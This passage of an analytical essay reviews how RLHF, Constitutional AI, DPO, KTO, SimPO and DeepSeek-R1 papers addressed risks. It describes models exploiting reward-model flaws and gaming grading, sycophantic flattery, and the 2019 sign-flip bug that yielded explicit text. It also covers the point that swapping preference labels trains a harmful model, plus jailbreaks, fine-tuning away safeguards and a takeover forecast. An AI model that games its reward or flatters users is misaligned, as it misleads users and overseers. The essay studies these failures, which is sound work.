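Bai and colleagues tested for the same weakness without new human ratings. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a chat assistant against one while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the assistant higher scores, which suggests that the assistant was exploiting that model's flaws. They noted that both reward models might share flaws, which this test would miss.

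They also found three comparisons that their largest reward model got confidently wrong. In each, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The worst case was a fluent explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors. They concluded more generally, in bold type, that "once model errors become sufficiently subtle, they will no longer be penalized appropriately".

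In *Constitutional AI*, too much training produced an assistant that scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valued" to its replies. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used 16 principles instead of one when labeling answers. When the AI model that labeled answers reasoned step by step before choosing, it ended up almost certain of its choice, so the team capped its confidence at 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference pushes two rewards only 0.4 apart, compared with 4.6 for a 99% preference. The team judged most of these remedies by reading the results, so how much each one helped is uncertain.

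### Training toward bad ends

One accident in 2019 showed how easily preference training can work in reverse. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone, with the usual KL penalty subtracted from the reward model's score. A bug in the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because the model would also earn reward for moving away from ordinary text. But the bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty too, which canceled the error in that term. In effect, the model was maximizing

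$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a bug that made a model seek low ratings instead of high ones while still writing fluent text. The instructions had told raters to mark down sexually explicit passages, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. The paper suggests giving raters a way to stop a training run, like the cord that lets workers halt a Toyota assembly line.

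Ziegler and colleagues described this as a lesson about bugs and did not mention that someone could do it on purpose. They were probably aware of the possibility, since OpenAI had publicly discussed the misuse of language models that same year, for example in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). But papers on training methods did not usually cover misuse.

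"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (September 2020) says that its techniques "enable malicious actors to more easily train models that cause societal harm". Someone could train a model to manipulate people's beliefs, make them dependent on the technology, or produce abuse aimed at particular individuals. These are misuses of the training method itself, the risk most specific to preference training. Six of the paper's nine authors had also worked on "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019), and both papers dealt with summarizing Reddit posts. The NeurIPS rule requiring a statement of broader impacts is an obvious explanation for the added discussion of risks, though the team was also using larger models and concern about misuse was already growing.

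Ouyang and colleagues warned about a different misuse, in which people prompt a finished model to generate misinformation or hateful content. They wrote that this is easier with a model that follows instructions better. Their impact section does not discuss someone repeating the training with harmful preferences, although four of the paper's lead authors had co-written the 2020 warning.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" goes further than the other papers on how to limit misuse. It considers three ways to handle access to a model. If a company releases the model openly, it can't easily prevent harmful uses. Restricting the model to a few organizations shuts out everyone else. Offering it through an online service lets the company monitor customers and cut off abusers, but gives the company more power and makes its decisions less transparent. OpenAI was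 already selling access through such a service, so it had a commercial interest in that option. The discussion is more credible because it lists that option's drawbacks.

Bai and colleagues returned to misuse of the method, naming censorship, fraud and misinformation. They wrote that anyone who can train a system to be harmless can "flip the sign" and get a harmful one. A footnote cites the 2019 accident, which another paper treats as a software bug, as proof of this dual use.

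Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every pair would also flip the sign, because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. The data in this paper were particularly suitable for that. To collect comparisons about harm, the team had crowdworkers provoke the assistant and then choose the *more harmful* of two answers. The main dataset had about 42,000 such comparisons, and to train a harmless assistant, the team had to treat the workers' choices as the rejected answers.

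When Bai and colleagues argued for publishing alignment data, they accepted that language models could do harm but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". This contradicts their remark about flipping the sign in the next part of the discussion. Publishing the data may still have been right, because other researchers could use it to check the results and a determined attacker could collect similar comparisons anyway. But these are reasons to accept a risk, and Bai and colleagues denied that there was one.

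The papers offer better evidence that training only for helpfulness creates risks. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful answer, because the most helpful reply to a harmful request is usually the most harmful one. *Constitutional AI* reports a related test on 64 prompts designed to provoke harm. As training went on, a helpful-only model became more harmful by this measure, while models also trained for harmlessness became less harmful. The team cautioned that raters might use the harm scale differently.

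In the same paper, Bai and colleagues explain most directly why progress on alignment can help bad actors. They write that moving from prompts to RLHF to their own method lowers the barrier to training models that do what "their creators intend", whatever that may be. RLHF usually takes tens of thousands of human labels, but here an AI model labeled 182,831 pairs of answers for harmlessness using 16 written principles. A malicious developer could write different principles, provided the labeling model would apply them. The researchers add that the first stage of their method might be especially accessible because it needs no reinforcement learning.

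"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also describes a risk for well-meaning developers. Human raters notice odd behavior while they work, so a team that no longer needs them may release a model that few people have observed closely. On the other hand, fewer people would have to spend their days trying to get models to produce vile text. The paper doesn't propose a minimum amount of human testing, which would have been a practical response to the risk.

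None of the four papers that mention misuse reports a way to stop people from training on harmful preferences, and it is hard to see how a method paper could offer one. But they show that authors can explain the risk in a few sentences. The impact section of *Constitutional AI* has only two paragraphs, but it covers misuse and false confidence better than much longer discussions do.

### Whose preferences count

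Any method that trains on preferences needs people to supply them. In 2017 it hardly mattered who those people were, because tasks such as making a simulated robot do a backflip were uncontroversial. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that for tasks on which people disagree about good behavior, researchers should not set the standard, and developers should hire raters from the groups that the technology affects.

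"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" defined a good summary by the researchers' own judgment and trained raters to agree with them. The paper explained that this was reasonable for summaries, but said it was probably inappropriate for tasks where people might disagree about what the model should do, and recommended involving the groups affected. OpenAI did not follow this recommendation with InstructGPT, which was meant for almost any request, including sensitive ones. It still selected contractors partly by how well they agreed with the researchers.

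Ouyang and colleagues openly described the limits of their human feedback. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the team had only one person judge most comparisons, so it couldn't tell where people disagreed. OpenAI wrote the contractors' instructions, and its customers supplied most of the prompts. Those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group toward the company's own contacts.

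"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" says it is not claiming that the researchers, hired labelers or API customers are "the right source of preferences". It suggests giving more weight to members of a minority when a text affects that minority, or training models that different groups could adapt to their own values. It adds that no system can satisfy everyone, so broader participation would not remove the need to choose whose preferences to follow.

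At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They objected to private companies making such decisions behind closed doors and proposed that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could build a shared dataset. In *Constitutional AI*, the researchers wrote the principles themselves in a "fairly ad hoc" way and said that a larger group should develop them in future.

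The written principles improved transparency, because anyone can read 16 sentences and object to one of them, while nobody can read 100,000 comparisons and work out what standard they imply. But the principles also left fewer people to decide what counts as harmful. Crowdworkers had applied their own ideas of harm, whereas now a few employees of one company wrote the standard and a model applied it. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* discusses the gain in transparency at length but mentions the narrower group of decision-makers only in a footnote.

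### Greater usefulness as a benefit and a risk

All six papers describe work meant to make the systems more useful. Ziegler and colleagues called their work important "both from a capability and safety perspective" and presented both as reasons in its favor.

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and compared them before and after RLHF on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Small models scored worse after RLHF. The two largest scored better when given no worked examples and about the same when given some. RLHF on ordinary conversation also made models that already specialized in code better at programming. They called these gains "alignment bonuses" and concluded that there was little reason to release a model without such training.

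This evidence is directly relevant to capabilities externalities, because the same training made large models safer in conversation and better at unrelated tasks. The paper never considers that this could be a drawback. Its authors had a serious argument for welcoming the improvement, since developers will readily adopt a safety measure that doesn't make their models less capable. But they also wrote that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability", and if alignment is seen that way, it is difficult even to ask whether alignment work adds too much capability.

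Stiennon and colleagues came closest to treating greater ability as a harm in itself. They wrote that their work made it more likely that many people would lose their jobs, because it helped machines do tasks that only people could do before, and that governments would need policies to deal with this. The passage is unusual because the harm comes from the method working as intended, without misuse or error. *Constitutional AI* also describes a downside to more obedient models, as do Ouyang and colleagues, but only if someone misuses the models.

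None of the six papers mentions that better preference training could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, the question that Christiano and his critics debated in 2023. Five of the six appeared before Hendrycks and Mazeika published their account of capabilities externalities in June 2022, so most of these authors had no standard term for the problem. They did know that they were making models more capable, because they measured the improvement.

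### What later research confirmed

Stiennon's finding on over-optimization soon became a research topic of its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters, because people would have been too expensive for so many experiments. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized against those, and tracked what happened to the gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When they chose the best of $n$ sampled answers, the gold score followed

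$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and with reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model, among other things, and differ between the two methods. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the best-of-$n$ score rises to 2.5 at $d = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 10$, while the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem. Bai and colleagues had already noticed that reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$ early in training. Gao and colleagues showed how the true score then departs from this trend, so that a developer could estimate in advance how much optimization is too much. However, their gold model only approximated human judgment and could not reveal errors that people share.

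Flattery is a clearer case of something the early papers missed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, for instance by giving up a correct answer when challenged. It traced this partly to the human ratings. In Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a person preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

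The six papers report the elements of this problem. Raters took shortcuts in 2019, and reward models preferred confident errors in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues also reported that InstructGPT went along with false assumptions, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of such questions in the training data and did not consider that raters might like answers that agree with them. Anthropic's publication of its data allowed others to find the pattern, which supports the case Bai and colleagues had made for sharing the data.

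*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest catalogue of such problems. It divides them into problems with human feedback, the reward model and the trained model, and separates those that better RLHF could solve from those that need a different approach. The second group includes the problems that people can't reliably judge very difficult tasks, that one reward model can't represent a diverse society, and that a model may behave badly in new situations even if every reward in training was correct. Comparing the six papers with this list and with later findings gives a rough measure of foresight.

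| Problem | What the six papers contain | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimizing a reward model | An example in 2017 and a measurement in 2020 | Yes |
| Raters rewarding what merely looks good | Copied summaries in 2019, subtle errors in April 2022 | Yes |
| Raters who don't represent the people affected | A warning in 2020 and details in March 2022 | Yes |
| Training on harmful preferences | Warnings in 2020, April 2022 and December 2022 | Yes |
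| Good behavior that doesn't carry over to new situations | A general concern in April 2022, with some evidence on bias | Partly |
| Flattery | Related errors, but no mention of the problem | No |
| Power-seeking by very capable systems | General remarks about more severe failures in future | No |
| Faster progress toward dangerous AI | Job losses only | No |

These papers mostly predicted problems that could be observed in their own experiments. This reflects well on the experimental work, but it also means that a self-assessment based only on a paper's results will tend to miss problems that appear with stronger models or wider use.

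Christiano has become much more pessimistic about the danger. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is one researcher's forecast, though he knows the method as well as anyone.

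This problem appeared as early as 2017, when a program played endless Pong rallies because they scored well on a flawed measure of what people wanted. Stiennon and colleagues expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to become more serious and harder to spot. They presented learning from human feedback as a promising way to reduce that risk, but did not connect it with their own finding, in the same paper, that after too much of this training the reward model's ratings run counter to human preferences. Christiano now regards training for reward as a source of the danger.

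The concern that models may be aligned only "on the surface" has also led to experiments. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had some evidence for this concern. RLHF made their models speak more positively about every racial and religious group, but the models' gender biases still closely matched those of the original language models. Bai and colleagues couldn't tell whether RLHF or their data was the cause.

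*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines how far alignment training carries over to different situations. Training older Claude models on cases similar to a test of fictional dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not their results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better and cut the model's own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

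These results suggest that training doesn't have to produce shallow alignment, since the content of the training data makes a large difference. But they come from one company's older models, and success on fictional dilemmas doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. The results also expose a weakness in the evidence from most preference training papers. If researchers test a model only on prompts like those it trained on, as the InstructGPT team largely did, they can't tell from a good score whether the model has learned anything more general.

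## What later method papers say, from DPO to reasoning models

Researchers who simplified or extended RLHF kept reporting technical failures but mostly stopped discussing misuse. None of the papers that introduced DPO, KTO, SimPO and GRPO in 2023 and 2024 warns that someone could use the method to train a model on harmful preferences. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of *DeepSeek-R1* published in *Nature* in September 2025, gives misuse more attention. That discussion is about the released model, not the method used to train it.

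### Five papers on the same grid

KTO and SimPO followed DPO. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues trained models on single answers marked as good or bad, so nobody had to compare two answers. In *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen removed the frozen copy of the starting model that DPO needs.

The five teams worked under different rules. DPO appeared at NeurIPS in 2023 and SimPO in 2024, and the conference used its paper checklist in both years. The SimPO preprint leaves out the completed checklist, which may contain more about social impact. KTO appeared at ICML, which requires an impact statement. DeepSeek posted *DeepSeekMath* and the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* online, where no conference rule applied.

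The table applies the six questions from the earlier RLHF papers.

| Method or model | Technical failure | Misuse | Capability gain as a harm | False confidence | Evidence | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2023 | Yes, possible over-optimization | No | No | Partly, an AI judge's verdicts depend on its instructions | Comparison of the AI judge with people | Chose the instructions that best matched people |
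| KTO, 2024 | Yes, may ignore useful but difficult examples | No | No | Partly, called for tests in real use | A theorem on conflicting preferences | Left fairer methods to future work |
| SimPO, 2024 | Yes, reward hacking and lower math scores | No | No | Partly, method does not consider safety or honesty | Tests of math, knowledge and truthfulness | Tested a remedy for the math scores |
| GRPO, 2024 | Yes, unreliable rewards | No | No | No | Error rate in a public dataset | Left sturdier algorithms to future work |
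| DeepSeek-R1 preprint, January 2025 | Yes, reward hacking | No | No | No | Test scores, including a cost of safety training | Used rules as rewards, trained for harmlessness |
| DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*, September 2025 | Yes, reward hacking | Yes, jailbreaks and fine-tuning | Through misuse, more workable plans | Partly, only "moderate" safety without extra controls | Safety benchmarks and jailbreak tests | Added a separate risk control system |

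All five teams mainly wanted better general performance or cheaper training, even though KTO has "alignment" in its full title. Their prominent papers show what researchers could leave out of very influential work, but five papers can't show how often other researchers discuss dual use, or whether those who set out to improve safety discuss it more.

### DPO and the lower barrier

Rafailov and colleagues ended their paper with open questions about DPO's technical limits. They had tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and did not know how DPO would behave in much larger ones. They also asked whether a slight drop in performance during training was over-optimization, and how well DPO would work on unfamiliar inputs.

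The DPO researchers' most useful disclosure is that their evaluation results depended on how they worded a question. They often used GPT-4 to judge summaries, because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. When they asked it only which summary was better, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to those of a model trained with PPO 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54%, so the choice of wording could have turned a win for DPO into a loss. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The researchers reported both GPT-4 results and used the second wording for their main comparisons, because GPT-4's answers to it matched people's judgments better overall.

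The dialogue experiment in "Direct Preference Optimization" used Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, but the paper reported only the win rate of DPO's answers. An assistant could raise its win rate by becoming more helpful, less harmful or both, and the reported results don't show which of these happened.

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO's simplicity as a benefit, writing that it "meaningfully reduces the barrier" to training language models on human preferences. Five months earlier, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had described a lower barrier as a risk, because it also helps people with bad intentions. Rafailov and colleagues cite both that paper and the April 2022 paper in which Bai, Jones and colleagues warned that anyone able to train a harmless system could "flip the sign" to get a harmful one.

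The KTO and SimPO papers also cite the April 2022 paper without repeating its warning. The risk may have seemed too obvious to mention, but a reader who learns about preference training from these later papers would find DPO's lower barrier described only as progress.

### What KTO does when people disagree

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With $\rho(y)$ as in the DPO loss, the default loss for an answer marked as good is

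$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{good}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\log \rho(y) - z_0)\big)$$

For a bad answer, the expression inside $\sigma$ changes sign. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. The loss for a good answer falls only if its likelihood rises by more than this general shift, so the model has to learn what distinguishes good answers.

In their impact statement, Ethayarajh and colleagues mainly discussed whose preferences a model learns. They wrote that public datasets don't represent the wider population, so a model may work less well for people whose views are missing. A model can also serve its user at the expense of everyone else. Because models influence what people like, wide use of KTO could make preferences more uniform.

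One of their concerns comes directly from the mathematics. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers summary A and the rest prefer summary B. The best solution under the DPO loss then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the earlier example, the starting model gives A a probability of 0.02 and B 0.04. If 60% of raters prefer A and $\beta = 1$, the trained model's ratio of A to B is $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$, so it still produces B more often, even though most raters prefer A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 29, and the model produces A far more often. DPO can therefore favor the minority's choice when the starting model already favors it and the penalty for moving away from that model is high. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that a KTO update instead makes the majority's choice relatively more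 likely, provided that good and bad answers carry equal weight.

The KTO paper's main text presents siding with the majority as an advantage of the method. Its impact statement adds that doing so conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as John Rawls's. This is a better disclosure than a general warning about bias because it identifies a property of this particular loss. A developer whose users disagree about a moral question can consider that property before choosing KTO.

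The statement says that good-or-bad labels are cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons, which "significantly lowers the barrier to data collection", and that this could help developers include under-represented groups. It does not cover malicious misuse. Easier collection could also help a propagandist, who could record which messages readers shared and treat those as the good answers.

The statement also does not mention greater capability. In one experiment using UltraFeedback, a dataset focused mainly on helpfulness, KTO raised a model's score on the GSM8K school mathematics test from 39.0% to 53.5%, while DPO raised it only to 40.0%. The main text reports the 13.5-point advantage over DPO as a reason to use KTO. The result is also close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality, because training on general preferences made the model much better at mathematics.

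### SimPO's measurements of its own side effects

SimPO's loss for one pair of answers is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. Dividing by length discourages the model from writing longer answers just to score better. The margin $\gamma$ requires the preferred answer to win by a certain amount. The frozen starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, no longer appears.

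Meng and colleagues acknowledged in their limitations section that SimPO "does not explicitly consider safety and honesty". They suggested adding constraints for both and using data and tests that put more emphasis on safety. They were candid about which aim of alignment they pursued, so a careful reader would not treat a high chat score as evidence of harmlessness.

The SimPO paper then weakened this point a little by citing good results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, as a sign of "potential for safety alignment". SimPO raised one model's score from 40.4% to 50.7%, though DPO and KTO scored higher on the same model. TruthfulQA partly measures accuracy, which is an ordinary capability, and contains no requests that a safe model should refuse.

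Meng and colleagues also measured how preference training changed scores on general tests. On GSM8K, they found that the choice of loss can make a large difference.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 38.5% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 38.8% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 57.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better preference labels | 68.7% | 54.5% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

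KTO's gain in mathematics appears again on Mistral-Base, but all three methods lowered the scores of the other two models. The effect of preference training on general ability therefore varies between models, and a paper that claimed no effect would need to test several of them for the claim to be reliable.

Users of a released Llama-3 model trained with SimPO complained that it had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, so the researchers investigated and added the results to the preprint. The released model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by an AI, had risen from 26.0% to 53.7%, but its mathematics score had fallen from 78.5% to 57.4% (measured under a different test setup from the table's). Halving the learning rate preserved nearly all the mathematical ability and still gave a win rate of 44.6%. With Google's Gemma 2, SimPO raised the win rate by about 21 points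 without any loss in mathematics.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to make much the same measurements. But Meng and colleagues treated the results only as evidence of quality. They discussed a drop in mathematics performance as a limitation but never considered whether a rise could be a risk.

The SimPO paper also warns that the method could "in principle" lead to reward hacking, because nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, though it reports seeing none with well-chosen settings. Çağatan and Akgün's runs without a KL penalty all over-optimized, which supports the concern. They don't confirm it, because their models kept producing new answers to be scored, while SimPO learns from a fixed dataset.

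A possible protection is to add a term that rewards the model for imitating the preferred answers. In Meng and colleagues' test, this raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%, so researchers who compete on chat benchmarks would have good reason to leave the term out.

### Two versions of DeepSeek-R1

The DeepSeek team described the limitations of its earlier work, *DeepSeekMath*, entirely as missing abilities. The model was weak at geometry and theorem proving, and it gained little from worked examples in a prompt. The team also treated a flawed reward model as a capability problem, warning that if the reward model could not handle unfamiliar questions, reinforcement learning might only make a model's answers more consistent without improving its fundamental abilities.

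The introduction to the January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* describes language models as closing the gap to artificial general intelligence, and the team wrote that its results show "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". The preprint has no section on ethics or safety and reports no safety benchmark. A short passage explains that the final stage of training used rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

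The only figures related to safety come from a test of short factual questions in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.7%, below the 68.0% of DeepSeek's earlier model V3. The team attributed the lower score to refusals learned in safety training, and estimated that R1 would otherwise have scored over 70%. The team did not explain why a safe model should refuse factual questions, or say which ones R1 refused.

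The article in *Nature* came out eight months later with much more on safety.

| Topic | Preprint, January 2025 | *Nature*, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety section | None | Two paragraphs, with a longer safety report in the supplement |
| Misuse | Not discussed | Jailbreaks, harmful plans and fine-tuning |
| Data for safety training | Not described | 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe |
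| Safety tests | None reported | Public and internal benchmarks, several languages, jailbreak attacks |
| Reward hacking | A reason to avoid reward models for reasoning | Also a limit on tasks that a program cannot check |

The new ethics statement covers three risks. Users can write prompts, known as jailbreaks, that trick the model into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives. Better reasoning can make such plans more practical. Because the model is public, others can also fine-tune it in ways that weaken its protections.

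The point about better reasoning comes closer than anything else in these papers to treating a capability gain as a harm, and it concerns the ability that the training was meant to improve. A model that reasons badly might produce a dangerous plan that doesn't work, so an evaluation that counted only refusals would miss whether better reasoning had made such plans more workable.

The article also reports that the team trained its helpfulness reward model on pairs of answers, but its safety reward model on individual answers labeled safe or unsafe. With separate labels, a reward model can learn to give two dangerous answers to a request for a bomb recipe a low score each. Comparing the two would teach it only that one is better than the other.

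According to the safety report, DeepSeek-R1's own safety is "moderate", comparable to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a risk control system raises it to a superior level. But DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone can run the model on their own computers without the risk control system and with only the moderate protection.

DeepSeek also released seven related models. One, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned only from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The other six are smaller models trained to imitate examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. Those examples may have included some refusals, but none of the seven models went through DeepSeek-R1's final training stage, which included rewards for harmlessness.

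The ethics statement offers no remedy for harmful fine-tuning and has little connection to the article's conclusion. There, the team predicts that machines trained in this way are "poised to surpass human capabilities" on tasks with a reliable way to check answers. The team also sees promise in letting models use tools, including biological or chemical reagents to test their results. That could speed up medical research, but the conclusion doesn't discuss misuse, even though this is an obvious place to do so.

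Peer review probably led to some of the additions, though the two versions alone can't prove it. The team also had eight months to respond to public attention and run more tests. In the post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic of the article asks what standards should apply to large models published as scientific achievements. The critic's formal commentary calls DeepSeek-R1 the first widely recognized large language model to go through formal peer review, so journals had little precedent to follow.

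Anyone could already have downloaded the model by September 2025, so the review could influence how people used it, by prompting a better description of its risks, but not whether DeepSeek released it.

### Small changes and their combined effect

Researchers can reasonably defend saying little about misuse and capability. If they hadn't published a new loss function, developers would have used another that works almost as well. How a loss function is used also depends on models and data that other people choose. Xu and colleagues relied on this argument in their NeurIPS checklist. Researchers who answer "not applicable" to the checklist's safeguards question also aren't denying that their method carries risks, because the question covers only released models and data.

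Some evidence supports the defense. Meng and colleagues found that the methods differed less when they started from a strong model and used better preference labels. In that setting, DPO and SimPO each had a 47.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. After a correction for answer length, which favors SimPO's shorter answers, SimPO led by only 5.5 points. Someone training a propaganda model would lose very little by using DPO instead of SimPO.

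In the same experiments, DPO raised the starting model's length-corrected win rate from 26.0% to 40.3%, replacing DPO with SimPO raised it to 44.7%, and better labels raised it to 53.7%. Together these changes doubled the win rate, while SimPO itself added 4.4 points, or 5.5 if the better labels come first. Mathematics scores fell along the way, so the gain is evidence of a more appealing chat assistant, not of greater general ability.

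Training has also become simpler with each method. RLHF with PPO can require four large networks, while GRPO needs at most three, DPO two and SimPO only the model in training. KTO does not need paired comparisons. The practical gains can be modest. For example, SimPO cut running time by roughly 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard version of DPO. But together, these methods have made preference training much easier for small teams, whatever preferences they want to use.

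These methods also spread quickly. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other losses, most of them published within about a year. By March 2025, there was enough research on DPO for a dedicated survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

GRPO is harder to assess. When DeepSeek introduced it in February 2024, its gains on mathematics tests were modest. Less than a year later, the company used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition more than quadrupled. GRPO may not have caused the larger gain, because the later model was also far bigger, trained for thousands of steps, and received rewards based on rules. PPO might have produced a similar result with more compute.

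*DeepSeekMath* has a section on how to make reinforcement learning more effective, which proposes harder questions, better search and more reliable rewards. The team couldn't have known how well DeepSeek-R1 would perform, but it was already planning research in that direction, which weakens the claim that nobody could have foreseen the method's uses. The paper could have included a sentence about what stronger reasoning might mean for safety.

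Researchers also tend to judge benefits and harms by different standards. Ethayarajh and colleagues highlighted a 13.5-point gain from "just swapping DPO for KTO", and Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO moved a Gemma model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena. If a change in the loss is important enough to advertise, it is hard to argue that it is too small to have consequences worth mentioning.

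The defense does justify brevity, since readers would learn nothing from the same page on propaganda in every paper about a new loss. A reference to an earlier discussion would often be enough, but that discussion has to exist. Xu and colleagues, who were studying DPO and its relatives, mentioned the risks of alignment methods in general without naming any. The original DPO paper contains no account of those risks either, so a reader looking for one would have to follow its citations back to the Anthropic papers of 2022.

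## The X-Risk Sheet and what happens when authors fill it in

The papers that introduced DPO and its successors rarely treat a gain in general ability as a possible harm, and no major conference requires authors to consider it. The X-Risk Sheet, which Hendrycks and Mazeika published as an appendix in 2022, is a voluntary questionnaire that raises the subject directly. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. For a safety paper, authors answer seven of the 15 questions in writing and the other eight with a checkbox.

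### What the questions are for

The first eight questions concern the work's long-term effect on advanced AI. Authors begin by explaining how the work is meant to reduce existential risk, ideally including likely objections and what would change their minds. Question 2 covers direct effects, such as making an AI system less likely to exploit a faulty objective, and question 3 covers diffuse effects, such as cheaper safety features or a company culture that takes safety more seriously. For question 4, authors describe a future scenario in which the research prevents a sudden, large loss of life, to separate work that might avert a catastrophe from work that is merely beneficial.

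The question on diffuse effects comes from how safety engineers in other industries study accidents. In a complex system, many factors usually contribute to a failure, and looking for a single root cause misses most of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore think it would be a mistake to require researchers to show that their work directly prevents a particular disaster.

The boxes cover possible weaknesses. Every tick counts against the work, although the sheet's instructions warn that no single answer is decisive.

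| Question | Authors tick the box if | Why a tick counts against the work |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Result fragility | The findings rest on strong assumptions, depend heavily on settings, or lack tests on leading models or tasks | Fragile results are less likely to influence how people build AI |
| 6. Problem difficulty | No practical system could plausibly do the task much better than people | A future human-level AI could make the work obsolete |
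| 7. Human unreliability | The approach relies strongly on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability | People make mistakes, and handcrafted methods may not last |
| 8. Competitive pressures | The approach costs a lot of capability or economic value | Companies may not adopt it unless regulators require it |
| 11. General tasks | The work advances a task that capabilities researchers already study | This suggests a capabilities externality |
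| 12. General goals | The work helps with broad aims such as reasoning, efficiency, helpfulness or executing clear instructions | This also suggests a capabilities externality |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | In people, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill | Improving the skill may improve intelligence in general |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Safety improves along with other capabilities, or because of them | The side effects on capability may be relatively large |

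Questions 9 to 14 concern the balance between safety and general capability. In question 9, authors explain how the work improves safety more than capability. In question 10, labeled "Red Teaming", they name a way the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". Hendrycks and Mazeika describe this as a devil's advocate question, meant to make authors identify drawbacks themselves. In question 15, authors can note uncertainties and explain their checkbox answers.

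A method can easily get a tick for reducing capability too much or for increasing it too much. One of the five example sheets Hendrycks and Mazeika completed is for adversarial training, which makes an image classifier more robust by training it on images altered to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and raises the cost of training. They ticked box 8 because of these drawbacks, but in question 9 they used the same loss of accuracy as evidence that the method improves the balance between safety and capability. Only something like model B in their diagram, which is safer and otherwise unchanged, would avoid both kinds of tick.

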